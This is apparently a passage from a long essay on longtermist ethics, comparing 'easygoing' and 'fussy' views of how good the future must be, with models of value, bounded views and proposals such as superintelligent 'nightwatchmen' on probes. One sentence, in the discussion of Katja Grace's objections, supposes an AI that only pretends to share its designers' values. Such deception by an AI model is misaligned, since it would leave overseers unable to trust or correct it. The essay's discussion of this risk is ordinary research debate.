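The gamble has an expected value of about 0.00001. If value is proportional to the number of star systems, the utopia is worth 10<sup>−22</sup>, so the gamble is about 10<sup>17</sup> times better. Anyone who holds this view and maximises expected value has to accept a 99.999% chance that everyone dies instead of a guaranteed world of peace and happiness. If value grows with the square root of the number of star systems, the gamble is still a million times better.

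If value grows logarithmically, the utopia is over a thousand times better than the gamble, and on the bounded view it is 80,000 times better. But one doesn't need an easygoing view to reject this particular gamble. Even someone who values the utopia at only 0.0001 should choose it over the gamble, which is worth a tenth as much.

The same problem appears in the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if the first head comes on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds £1 to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, and someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. If the value of money has an upper limit, the game is worth only a finite amount. Likewise, if the value of futures has an upper limit, a small enough chance of even the best future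 isn't worth a large sacrifice.

Common intuition favors a guaranteed utopia over a gamble on something better. Forethought's writers say that by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia and accepting a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. In their informal polls, people generally refused to take a 50% chance of death for a chance at an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

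Those intuitions may be unreliable, though. The people polled may simply have wanted not to die, and few people can imagine the difference between one happy solar system and 10<sup>22</sup> of them. The objection to fanaticism applies only to extreme gambles, so it gives no reason to prefer the utopia to a 90% chance of a near-best future.

### Settling for good enough

Someone can also admit that a better future is possible and decline to pursue it. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people and firms often set a standard for what would satisfy them and stop searching once they find an option that meets it, which is called satisficing. But he assumed that a firm with several satisfactory options would choose the best one it knew about.

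The philosopher Michael Slote goes further. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), he argues that a rational person may turn down something better even when it is freely available. An office worker who is neither hungry nor full may refuse a free snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. A fairy-tale hero granted a single wish may ask only for enough money to keep a family comfortable, knowing that a larger sum would bring more benefit but not wanting it. Slote adds that someone who doesn't know how much each extra coin would help them can hardly name the best possible sum. People who tried to specify the best possible future to an AI would have a similar difficulty.

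These examples are about a person's own good. Only the office worker misses out on the snack, but people who choose goals for a superintelligence are choosing for everyone. Slote has also defended satisficing in ethics, where it means that people need only bring about good enough results. Slater explains in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected this theory because it allows people to do less good for no reason. For example, it would allow a rescuer to press a button that saves eight people instead of one that saves ten, if eight is enough.

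Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to repair the theory by limiting the effort that morality can demand, while requiring people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. Slater argues that this version has a different flaw. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes instead that people should do enough good in proportion to the burden they bear. Either repair would excuse engineers from spending their whole lives looking for a slightly better design, but would give them little excuse for choosing the worse of two designs that are equally easy to build.

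Satisficing also doesn't change how valuable a future is. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, someone who settles for it still gives up nearly all the available value, even if settling is morally permissible.

### People who never exist

Person-affecting views deny that a smaller future has to be worse. On the simplest version, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If people never settle a distant galaxy, the trillions who might have lived there never exist, so nobody is worse off. Common-sense utopia could then be close to the best possible future, if the people who do exist live about as well as they can.

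However, the same reasoning applies to extinction. If everyone alive died painlessly tomorrow, they would lose the rest of their lives, but later generations would lose nothing because they would never exist. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is unclear how bad premature extinction would be on a person-affecting approach. A view on which people have no duty to fill the galaxies may therefore also give them little reason to secure a good future lasting billions of years.

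Large choices about AI would also change who is born. If entirely different people would live in a free future and in a moderately oppressive one, and all of them would be glad to be alive, then the oppressive future is not worse on the simplest person-affecting view. Supporters of the view can add principles to avoid this result, but those principles might bring back the conclusion that leaving galaxies unsettled is a loss.

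### Which outcomes count as OK

Maxipok depends on a definition of existential catastrophe, and Greaves shows how hard it is to give one. It can't just mean extinction, because humanity will die out eventually whatever people do, and its replacement by equally happy and intelligent successors might not be a catastrophe. And a permanent worldwide tyranny could be about as bad as extinction even if nobody died.

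Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the future's value. On that definition, helping someone across the road would be a catastrophe if it set off a chain of accidents that ended in a world dictatorship a century later. People living under a new dictatorship also couldn't be sure that they had suffered an existential catastrophe, because the dictatorship might soon collapse. Greaves suggests that it may be more natural to define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which depends on what the evidence supports at the time.

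People who agree on that definition can still disagree about what has value. Suppose that humanity settles permanently into common-sense utopia and never leaves the solar system. On the bounded view in the table, humanity has kept 80% of the possible value, and the outcome is clearly OK. If value is proportional to the number of star systems, humanity has lost almost all of the possible value, and the utopia is an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, supporters of the first view should try to bring this future about, and supporters of the second should try to prevent it. People therefore have to decide how good a future must be to count as an "OK outcome" before they can apply the rule.

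A list of plainly described disasters, such as extinction and permanent tyranny, would be easier to agree on. It would be a good guide as long as those disasters were the main danger, but it could leave out disasters nobody has foreseen.

### How good a small fraction can be

Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia* with William MacAskill, warns against treating a low score as a description of what a future would be like. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he says that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value may sound barren, but that its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

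Moorhouse also thinks that some easygoing positions are coherent, though less defensible than they first appear. For example, someone might want only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. They could then be satisfied even if others with different values shaped almost the entire future.

A reader in the same thread argues for reliable improvement over a search for the best. The reader compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and suggests making it better at finding good waters instead of steering for one small island it will probably miss. Suppose aiming for the best future has a 5% chance of success and otherwise ends in extinction. Its expected value is about 0.05 of the best future's value, so a reliable future worth 0.1 would be better. But a reliable future worth 0.0001 would be much worse, so the argument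 depends on how much value a good but imperfect future has.

The choice is less stark if a good future can later become a better one. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that spent a million years in common-sense utopia before setting out for other galaxies would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached. Even someone who thinks value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached could accept the utopia as a starting point, as long as its inhabitants remained safe and free to change course.

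## The case that small errors can lose most of the value

Settling for a partly good future is reasonable only if value falls slowly as a future gets further from the best possible one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it can fall very fast in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He claims that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth".

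Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the most enjoyable experience and replay it until the end of time. One that valued the feeling of making a discovery or finding love, but not the real thing, might have the feeling forever and never do either. One that valued discoveries but not experience might fill the universe with discoveries and leave no conscious being to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one missing value would be this serious, though not that every one would be.

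Yudkowsky thinks most goal-seeking agents would explore only until they found a good enough option, and then repeat it. He sees the human wish for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution, so he doesn't expect every intelligent mind to get bored of endless repetition.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples remove a whole component of value and so tell us little about smaller errors. A drawing of a face with no nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, people writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, while an AI that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get the proportions slightly wrong.

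How much value an error loses can depend on the kind of error. Suppose a civilisation spends a share *x* of its resources on happiness and the rest on variety, and the value of the result is √(*x*(1 − *x*)). The best split is half and half. An AI that gave happiness 60% of the weight would choose *x* = 0.6 and lose only 2% of the value, while an AI that ignored variety would choose *x* = 1 and lose all of it.

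Grace adds that human values are a region rather than a single point. People might still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that region might do no worse than another human would. Grace accepts that the error could be far larger if an AI only pretended to share the values its designers wanted.

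The comparison with faces has a weakness, because a program that draws faces produces typical ones, while an AI with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. If its estimate for each possible use of resources is off by at most 5% of the best use's value, the use it rates highest will be worth at least 90% of the best. But one badly overrated use among trillions could ruin the result, because the search would tend to find it. People may also find it harder to recognise a bad world than a malformed face, which they notice at once.

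### How a happy world could fall short

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop a broader argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, the August 2025 Forethought essay that introduced the terms "easygoing" and "fussy". They conclude that a world of abundance, in which everyone gets most of what they want for themselves, could still lose most of its potential value, and that its inhabitants might not notice.

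Population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, provides an example. Suppose the same resources could support either a million people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a billion with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better. A critical-level view adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some positive level. If that level is 2, the smaller population is worth 98 million and the larger one is worth minus one billion. A civilisation that chose the larger population could therefore have achieved the better outcome or one worse than an empty world, depending on which view is right.

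People could make similar mistakes about what makes a life good. If only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to friendship, knowledge and achievement might waste resources that could have supported far more intense bliss. But if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines might have almost no value.

Owners might also treat digital minds as mere software, even though the minds had moral claims of their own. If societies instead gave digital minds full voting rights, the minds might soon outnumber human voters and control how everyone lives, which would be a great loss if human values have special importance. Forethought also mentions that a few people could seize most of outer space under a first-come rule, while equal shares could leave much of it with people who waste it. Some environmentalists might want to leave nearly all of it untouched.

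An error about time could lose just as much value. People who discount future value by 2% a year would accept losing half a unit every year, starting in 200 years, in return for one extra unit next year. Over a million years, they would give up about 500,000 units to gain one. A footnote in *better futures*, Forethought's collected edition of the essays, gives a similar example, but its losses begin after 150 years, which is slightly too early for someone with that discount rate to accept the trade.

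These cases show that a future can't be near-best on every moral view at once, but they don't by themselves show that the target is narrow on the correct view. Forethought gives two further arguments for the second claim, one based on a model in which value is a product and the other on a classification of moral views.

### Value as a product

The model multiplies *N* factors, such as happiness and freedom, each independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One low factor can then ruin a future that scores well on average. Forethought gives the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021.

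The average score of each factor is ½, so the average value of the future is (½)<sup>*N*</sup>. With five factors, this is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. Forethought gives the best feasible future in this model a value of 0.48. However, that figure is for the 99.9th percentile, and the essay defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th. The chance that the product exceeds *x* is

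1 − *x* Σ (ln(1/*x*))<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to *N* − 1.

Setting this chance to one in ten thousand gives *x* = 0.64 for five factors. A mostly-great future must have at least half the value of the best feasible one, so raising the benchmark from 0.48 to 0.64 lowers the share of futures that would be mostly great from about 1.6% to about 0.6%. Forethought suggests calling a view fussy if fewer than about 1% of futures would be mostly great without a serious effort to bring about the best outcome. The five-factor model therefore counts as fussy only with the corrected benchmark of 0.64.

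| Number of factors | Average future | Best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future | Value if every factor is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.03% | 0.12 |

The last column shows how small losses accumulate. A civilisation that gets each of twenty factors 90% right keeps only 12% of the value of a perfect future. To keep half, it would have to get each factor about 87% right if there were five factors, 93% if there were ten, or 97% if there were twenty.

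The same futures look much better when compared with the best feasible future. With five factors, a score of 0.9 on each gives 92% of the best feasible value, which is near-best. With twenty factors, it gives about 200 times the best feasible value, because the table's benchmark assumes the factors vary by luck. The chance of scoring at least 0.9 on all twenty independent factors is one in 10<sup>20</sup>, so a sample of ten thousand futures would almost certainly include none that did. If a well-informed forecaster expected people to work deliberately on every factor, the best feasible future would be much closer to perfect.

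A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a 2025 summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In the model with twenty factors, a perfect future is worth about 1,700 times as much as the best feasible one, so a scale that ends near the 99.99th percentile would leave out most of the possible value.

### What the product model assumes

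Nobody has measured these factors, and the result depends heavily on how they vary. If each of five factors were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59, and more than nine in ten would be mostly great. A uniform spread from 0 to 1 assumes that a civilisation is as likely to achieve almost no freedom as almost complete freedom.

The factors may also rise and fall together. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be better at judging what makes a life good. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would rise from 0.03 to 0.17 and the chance of a mostly-great future from 0.6% to 13%, even though each factor's average score would still be ½. In the discussion of MacAskill and finm's summary, Moorhouse notes that making the factors more correlated could greatly improve the expected value of the future.

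Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-In*, raises a practical objection in the same discussion. If value is a product of very many factors, a civilisation that fixes one factor will still get many others wrong. Raising the future's value from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> of the best possible multiplies it by ten but adds very little in absolute terms. Shulman thinks people can do more good by preventing a disaster in a world that would otherwise get nearly everything right. MacAskill replies that the objection is much weaker with five factors than with a hundred, and that people could also try to improve many factors together.

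The model also allows no future worse than extinction, since a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. Letting one factor go below zero changes which choices come out best under the model. If four factors score 0.9 and the treatment of digital minds scores −0.5, the future is worth −0.33, and spreading that civilisation to more galaxies would make things worse. Letting several factors go negative doesn't work, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a future with both cruelty and tyranny could be rated better than extinction.

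The product model illustrates well how a single large error, or many small ones, can lose most of the value, but it is weak evidence for how likely that is.

### When value grows in proportion to resources

Views are classified first by how the greatest achievable value grows with a civilisation's resources. On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value. If a civilisation uses a share *s* of the resources it could reach, and gets on average a fraction *e* of the value that the best use would produce, its future is worth *s* × *e* of the greatest achievable value. Using 70% of the resources at 70% efficiency gives 0.49, just short of a mostly great future.

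On a linear view, half the accessible resources, used perfectly, would be enough for a mostly-great future. Forethought's claim that such a future needs almost all of them, put to a very specific use, is therefore too strong. But a civilisation confined to one galaxy would still fall short, and so might one that settled every galaxy and used them badly.

How much value a civilisation loses by using its resources badly depends on how much better the best use is than the others. If the value of different uses is spread evenly between zero and the maximum, a civilisation that divides its resources equally among them gets half the greatest possible value. If instead one use out of a thousand is worth 1,000 per unit of resources and the rest are worth 1 each, dividing the resources equally gets only about 0.2%.

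Forethought expects something like the second case, a fat-tailed distribution in which a few uses are far better than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are distributed this way. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Forethought thinks he was probably exaggerating, but adds that minds very different from ours might have much stronger experiences.

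This evidence is suggestive at best. Wealth and citations are not good in themselves, and the survey depends on people's memories and on how they put numbers to feelings. None of it measures how much value different kinds of mind would produce from the same amount of energy.

Forethought also argues that anyone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should average over the possibilities, and that the resulting distribution is fat-tailed. That is true of the average, but it doesn't make the target narrow. Someone who thinks the two cases above are equally likely should give equal division about a 50% chance of being mostly great, provided the civilisation uses everything it can reach.

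Views on which value grows faster than resources are fussier still. Forethought calls them "ultra-fanatical", because they can imply that a high risk of extinction is worth accepting to settle space slightly faster. The essay also sets aside views with diminishing returns but no upper limit, because it says they share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. That may be a good reason to reject these views, but some of them are quite easygoing. If value grows as the logarithm of resources well used, a civilisation that settles all 10<sup>22</sup> star systems but uses each only a thousandth as well as possible still gets 86% of the value.

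### A limit on the value of the whole universe

A bounded view, which puts an upper limit on value, may make a modest future good enough, depending on what the limit covers.

Suppose the limit covers the whole universe, and the universe's value is *x*/(*x* + 1,000), where *x* is the amount of good in it. Distant aliens have already produced 1,000 units, and humanity can add at most one. If humanity adds half a unit, it achieves 50.01% of the value it could have added. The curve is almost straight over that short range, so the view is linear in practice and as fussy as other linear views.

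Forethought thinks this is the realistic case because the universe is probably far larger than the part we can see and likely to contain many other civilisations, though nobody has found one yet. If humanity is alone, a low limit could still make a modest future close to the best possible one.

To avoid depending on aliens, a view can limit only the difference that humanity makes. Forethought objects that such views can favour an option that gives a worse chance of every level of value. For example, suppose a coin toss has already determined whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10, but nobody knows the result. Humanity can choose between two plans:

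- Plan A adds 1 in either case, so the total is 1 or 11.
- Plan B adds 11.1 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 8.9 if it is worth 10, so the total is 11.1 or 1.1.

Plan B gives the better set of totals, since 1.1 is more than 1, 11.1 is more than 11, and all four totals are equally probable. But someone who cares about the difference humanity makes, and puts a low limit on how much that difference can count for or against a plan, will choose A. Plan A is certain to make an improvement, whereas B is equally likely to make a large improvement or do great harm.

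### One part in 10<sup>22</sup>

Even a limit on humanity's own contribution doesn't guarantee an easygoing view. Suppose we add up all the goods, such as happy lives, and apply a function *f* with a maximum of 1. We then do the same for the bads, such as miserable lives, and subtract the result. The value of the future is *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), where *g* and *b* are the amounts of good and bad. Forethought shows that one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of bads can be enough to spoil such a future:

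1. Measure goods in common-sense utopias, each filling one star system. If one utopia with no bads is at least mostly great, *f*(1) is at least ½.
2. Let a civilisation fill all 10<sup>22</sup> star systems in the affectable universe. The goods are then so plentiful that *f*(*g*) is almost exactly 1.
3. Let one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources produce bads instead. That is one star system's worth, so *b* = 1 and *f*(*b*) is at least ½.
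4. The value of the future is therefore no more than 1 − ½ = ½.

With the bounded formula used earlier, *f*(*n*) = (9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)/(9<sup>*n*</sup> + 1), *f*(1) is 0.8, so this enormous civilisation is worth only 0.2, while a single utopia that never spread and had no bads would be worth 0.8. To be near-best, the enormous civilisation would have to keep its bads below about 9% of one star system's worth.

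Even this tiny fraction involves a lot of suffering. A star system's worth of bads is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good, which means something like a hundred billion people are miserable at any time. It may not be absurd for that to matter a great deal. However, even a society much better than any in history would fail the test. If one life in a trillion were as bad as the others were good, the bads would fill ten billion star systems and cancel all the value.

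The result doesn't depend much on treating goods and bads symmetrically. If bads had to fill a whole galaxy to reach half their maximum weight, the limit would rise only to one part in 20 billion. If the weight of bads had no maximum, as many people would say of suffering, even a future with fewer bads could be worse than extinction.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that one solar system is enough for a mostly-great future. Suppose instead that both curves reach half their maximum at 10<sup>20</sup> star systems. A civilisation that fills the affectable universe, achieves only 5% of the possible good and produces bads equal to 0.5% of the possible good is then worth about 0.72. Forethought's classification leaves out this fairly easygoing view. But the view makes common-sense utopia almost worthless, and there is no obvious reason why the limit on value should match the size of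 the affectable universe.

### Adding goods and bads together

The remaining option is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, so that the value is *f*(*g* − *b*). This can rank outcomes differently from counting goods and bads separately. With the same formula, ten units of good and one of bad are worth only 0.2 if we count them separately, but almost 1 if we count them jointly. Five units of good with no bads are worth slightly less than 1 under either method, so they rank above the first outcome when we count separately and below it when we count jointly.

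Joint counting makes a mostly-great future so much easier to reach that many people would not accept the view. If 51% of the affectable universe's resources produced goods and 49% produced equally weighty bads, the future would count as almost the best possible, because the goods would still outweigh the bads by an enormous amount.

Forethought describes a further difficulty called scale-tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly offset a million galaxies of happiness, so that the future is worth 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises its value to 0.8, while adding one star system of suffering instead lowers it to −0.8. It is hard to believe that such a small change could turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly-great one, or the reverse.

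In the discussion of MacAskill and finm's summary, a reader proposes avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One extra utopia then hardly changes the average across two million galaxies, so the value stays close to 0. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed the simplest version of this idea, and accepts that it solves the problem. But he says the view must still apply to the difference humanity makes, or the existence of aliens would make it linear in practice. He also thinks that, on this view, the possibility of terrible futures would probably make early extinction better than survival.

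That worry applies to any view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. But if a view limits both, further suffering in a world already close to the lower limit would count for almost nothing, so people might accept a 50% chance of vastly more suffering for a 50% chance of escaping it.

### A view that rewards variety

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (April 2026), MacAskill presented a theory he had developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It is partly a response to what Forethought's newsletter version calls the monoculture problem, which is that on standard theories, once technology can copy minds perfectly, the ideal future is one optimal life repeated as many times as possible. Yudkowsky expected a similar world from a mind without boredom.

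MacAskill explains in replies to comments on *The Saturation View* that, on the new view, the value of a life or experience depends partly on how many similar ones already exist, and near-duplicates add less and less. As a toy example, suppose there are a thousand equally valuable kinds of experience, and a few star systems are enough to get nearly all the value from each. A universe filled with one kind would have 0.1% of the greatest possible value, while a few thousand varied star systems would have nearly all of it. Such a view would be fussy about variety, though not about size. How fussy it is overall depends on how many kinds there are, how alike two experiences must be to count as the same kind, and how quickly the value from each kind levels off.

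Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist can't map the possible experiences in advance, because people discover what is worth valuing by living in different ways. It also describes a dilemma about suffering: if the badness of similar suffering also levels off as it accumulates, a trillion tortured lives may be hardly worse than a billion, but if it doesn't, a tiny chance of immense suffering can dominate every decision. MacAskill acknowledges this dilemma, which is also a problem for the simpler bounded views.

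### When nobody knows which view is right

Most people are unsure which of these views is correct. They might average the scores, weighting each view by how likely they think it is, but the result depends on how they compare a unit of value on one view with a unit on another. Forethought illustrates this with three views that someone considers equally likely.

| View of value | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
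|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limited above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limited above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

A simple average across the three views gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, which counts as mostly great, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on each view. Forethought finds this assumption implausible, because the unlimited view would then lose weight whenever astronomers discovered that the universe was larger.

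Another method is to match the scores of two views where the views agree. The unlimited view and the view limited only above both count bads in proportion to their amount, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both. We therefore multiply every score on the unlimited view by 10,000. The two limited views already agree on how much good futures matter, so we leave their scores unchanged.

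Forethought compares two plans. The safety-focused plan has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The average values below give the near-best future the best score in the table and the dystopia the worst. They can be compared only within each row, because the rows use different units.

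| What the views have in common | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The pairwise agreements about bads and goods | 167 | 1,667 |

The same person, with the same moral beliefs and forecasts, should therefore regard the upside-focused plan as either a catastrophe or ten times better than the safe one. Forethought also considers a statistical method that gives each view's scores the same variance. On its assumptions, the two plans then score nearly equally, with the safe one slightly ahead.

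Forethought infers that views without limits should usually have more influence on choices between good futures, which makes the combined view fussy. Under the pairwise method, even a small doubt about easygoing views can be enough to do this. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in the two limited views and 1% in the unlimited one. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 0.8 and the best feasible future about 101, so the utopia has less than 1% of the best future's value. If the gap between extinction and the best future instead counts equally on every view, the same person should value the utopia at 79% of the best future.

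## What a near-best but imperfect outcome would look like

Suppose a civilisation gains control of 95% of the resources it could ever have reached. One per cent of its regions fail and produce nothing of value, and the rest produce 90% of the value that the best use of their resources would. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. If value is proportional to resources, this future is worth

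0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

times as much as one in which every region is perfect. If a perfect future is also the best feasible one, the flawed future is mostly great but not near-best. But the best feasible future may itself fall short of perfection. If it is worth only 94% of a perfect future, the flawed civilisation scores 0.9 against it and is near-best after all.

The first figure is physically achievable with some margin. Ships that kept up 99% of light speed would reach about 97% of the matter that light could, so the civilisation could also wait a long time before setting out. The failure rate is harder to meet, since over a trillion years it requires an average hazard of no more than about 10<sup>−14</sup> per year in each region. Error correction could keep random faults below that rate, but not faults that affect every copy at once.

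An outcome with 90% of the best possible value is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows what the best use of a galaxy is. In the product model with five factors, each factor has to reach about 98% of its best level for the total to reach 90%. With twenty factors, each has to reach about 99.5%.

Better use of resources would also improve the total most. Preventing every failure would add less than 0.01, and reaching the missing 5% of resources would raise the total to 0.89, but raising how well resources are used from 90% to 96% would make the future near-best.

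### Failing empty and failing badly

The calculation gives a failed region a value of zero, as if its machines had stopped and left only rock and dust. A region could instead fill with suffering. If a failed region is *k* times as bad as the best use of the same resources is good, the future is worth about

0.846 − 0.0095*k*.

With *k* = 1, the future is still worth 0.84. It is no longer mostly great once *k* passes about 36, and it is worse than extinction once *k* passes about 89. The table compares empty regions with regions where *k* = 1, under several of the views of value described earlier.

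| View of value | Failed regions are empty | Failed regions are full of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| As the square root of resources | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Limited, with bads subtracted from goods first | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Limited, with goods and bads counted separately | almost 1 | about 0 |
| Goods limited, bads unlimited | almost 1 | −94 |

On the limited views in the table, a common-sense utopia around a single star is already worth 0.8. The last row also assumes that the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. On MacAskill and Tarsney's saturation view, the score would depend mainly on how many kinds of good life the civilisation contained, and none of the three figures measures this.

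If the failed regions are empty, this future is at least mostly great on every view in the table. If they are full of suffering, it is no longer better than extinction on two of those views. On the view that counts goods and bads separately, cutting the failure rate from 1% to one in a million would make no difference, because 10<sup>16</sup> star systems of suffering would still be far more than enough to reach the limit on bads.

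It may therefore be better to control how regions fail than to prevent every failure. Suppose a safeguard shut down every region that turned cruel, but also shut down another 1% of regions by mistake. If value is proportional to resources, the safeguard would prevent a loss of 0.0095 but cause one of about 0.0086, so it would barely be worth having. If goods and bads count separately, the safeguard would raise the value of the future from about 0 to almost 1.

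### Keeping failures local

The example also assumes that each failure harms only the region where it occurs. If each failure ruined a group of 100 regions, the future would be worth 0.31 with empty failures and −0.29 with cruel ones, on the view that value is proportional to resources.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes three ways one settlement could do great harm even if no settlement could conquer another. Settlers might race to claim resources and burn up much of what they claimed in order to launch faster probes. A reckless settlement might set off vacuum decay, if physics allows it. A cruel one might create immense suffering, and the defences that protect peaceful settlements from attack would also protect it from intervention.

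Punishment would come too late, because news of a crime could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Robert Nozick's idea of a state that does little more than keep the peace and enforce contracts. The nightwatchman would be more powerful than anyone in the new settlement, but would enforce only a short code: respect other people's property, don't destroy the universe and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. No probe could leave the settlement without a copy.

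The proposal requires 100% reliability, possibly through backups, error correction and formally verified software. These could make failures very rare, but not impossible. With 10<sup>22</sup> star systems, a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure in each would mean about ten billion failures. The failures would affect only a tiny share of the systems if they stayed local, but even one would be unacceptable if it could destroy everything within reach.

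Identical nightwatchmen might also share a bug. Using several designs would reduce this danger but increase the chance that at least one design was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had isolated the galaxies, though nothing would then prevent a cruel settlement from creating suffering at home.

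### The long reflection and viatopia

A civilisation that doesn't know the best use of its resources needs a way to find out. MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what the most flourishing society would be. *What is existential security?*, a forum post, quotes Ord's three-phase plan from *The Precipice*, in which humanity first makes existential risk low and keeps it low, then carries out the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential. Even if the reflection lasted a million years, almost all of the galaxies we could reach now would still be reachable.

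In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the more general idea of a viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill compares a viatopia to high ground, which lost travellers should climb even if they don't yet know where they are going.

Such a society would have things useful for almost any goal, including scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Its debates would favour better arguments over time, and its institutions would be hard to overturn.

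MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and to "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for solving the most urgent problems one by one. Earlier utopias often look terrible to later generations, and solving problems one by one gives little guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. Viatopia doesn't settle that question yet either. MacAskill calls the list of features provisional, and the definition includes no test for whether a society is on track.

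In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill recommends that major new institutions be explicitly temporary and lapse unless their members renew them. A practical model is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later.

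*Carving up the future*, a 2026 forum post, suggests first agreeing on outcomes to rule out, because people may agree on these long before they agree on an ideal. Its examples include immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. Even a short list needs careful definitions. A ban on torture, for example, requires a way to recognise pain in a mind unlike any that exists now.

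Institutions that can correct old mistakes can also make new ones. Forethought raises this problem for the nightwatchmen. If their code is too hard to change, it may block moral progress, and if it is too easy to change, someone may rewrite it for bad ends.

In a simple model, whether a civilisation should make its first rules permanent depends on how often reviews remove mistakes and how often they introduce them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rules contain a serious mistake. Each review has a 50% chance of removing an existing mistake and, if there is none, a 1% chance of introducing one. After ten reviews, the chance that the rules contain a mistake is about 2%, compared with 30% if the civilisation had made its first rules permanent. But if reviews are as likely to introduce mistakes as to remove them, the chance of a mistake rises towards 50%, and the civilisation should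 have kept its first rules. Correctable institutions are therefore valuable only if people are persuaded by good arguments more often than by bad ones.

### Why people might never agree

Even a long and honest debate might not end in agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that it is unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They would have to want whatever is good, even if it differs from what they favour now.

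People with very different values agree today that health and wealth are important. But these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become unchanging bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants might see little value in it.

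Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation that members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

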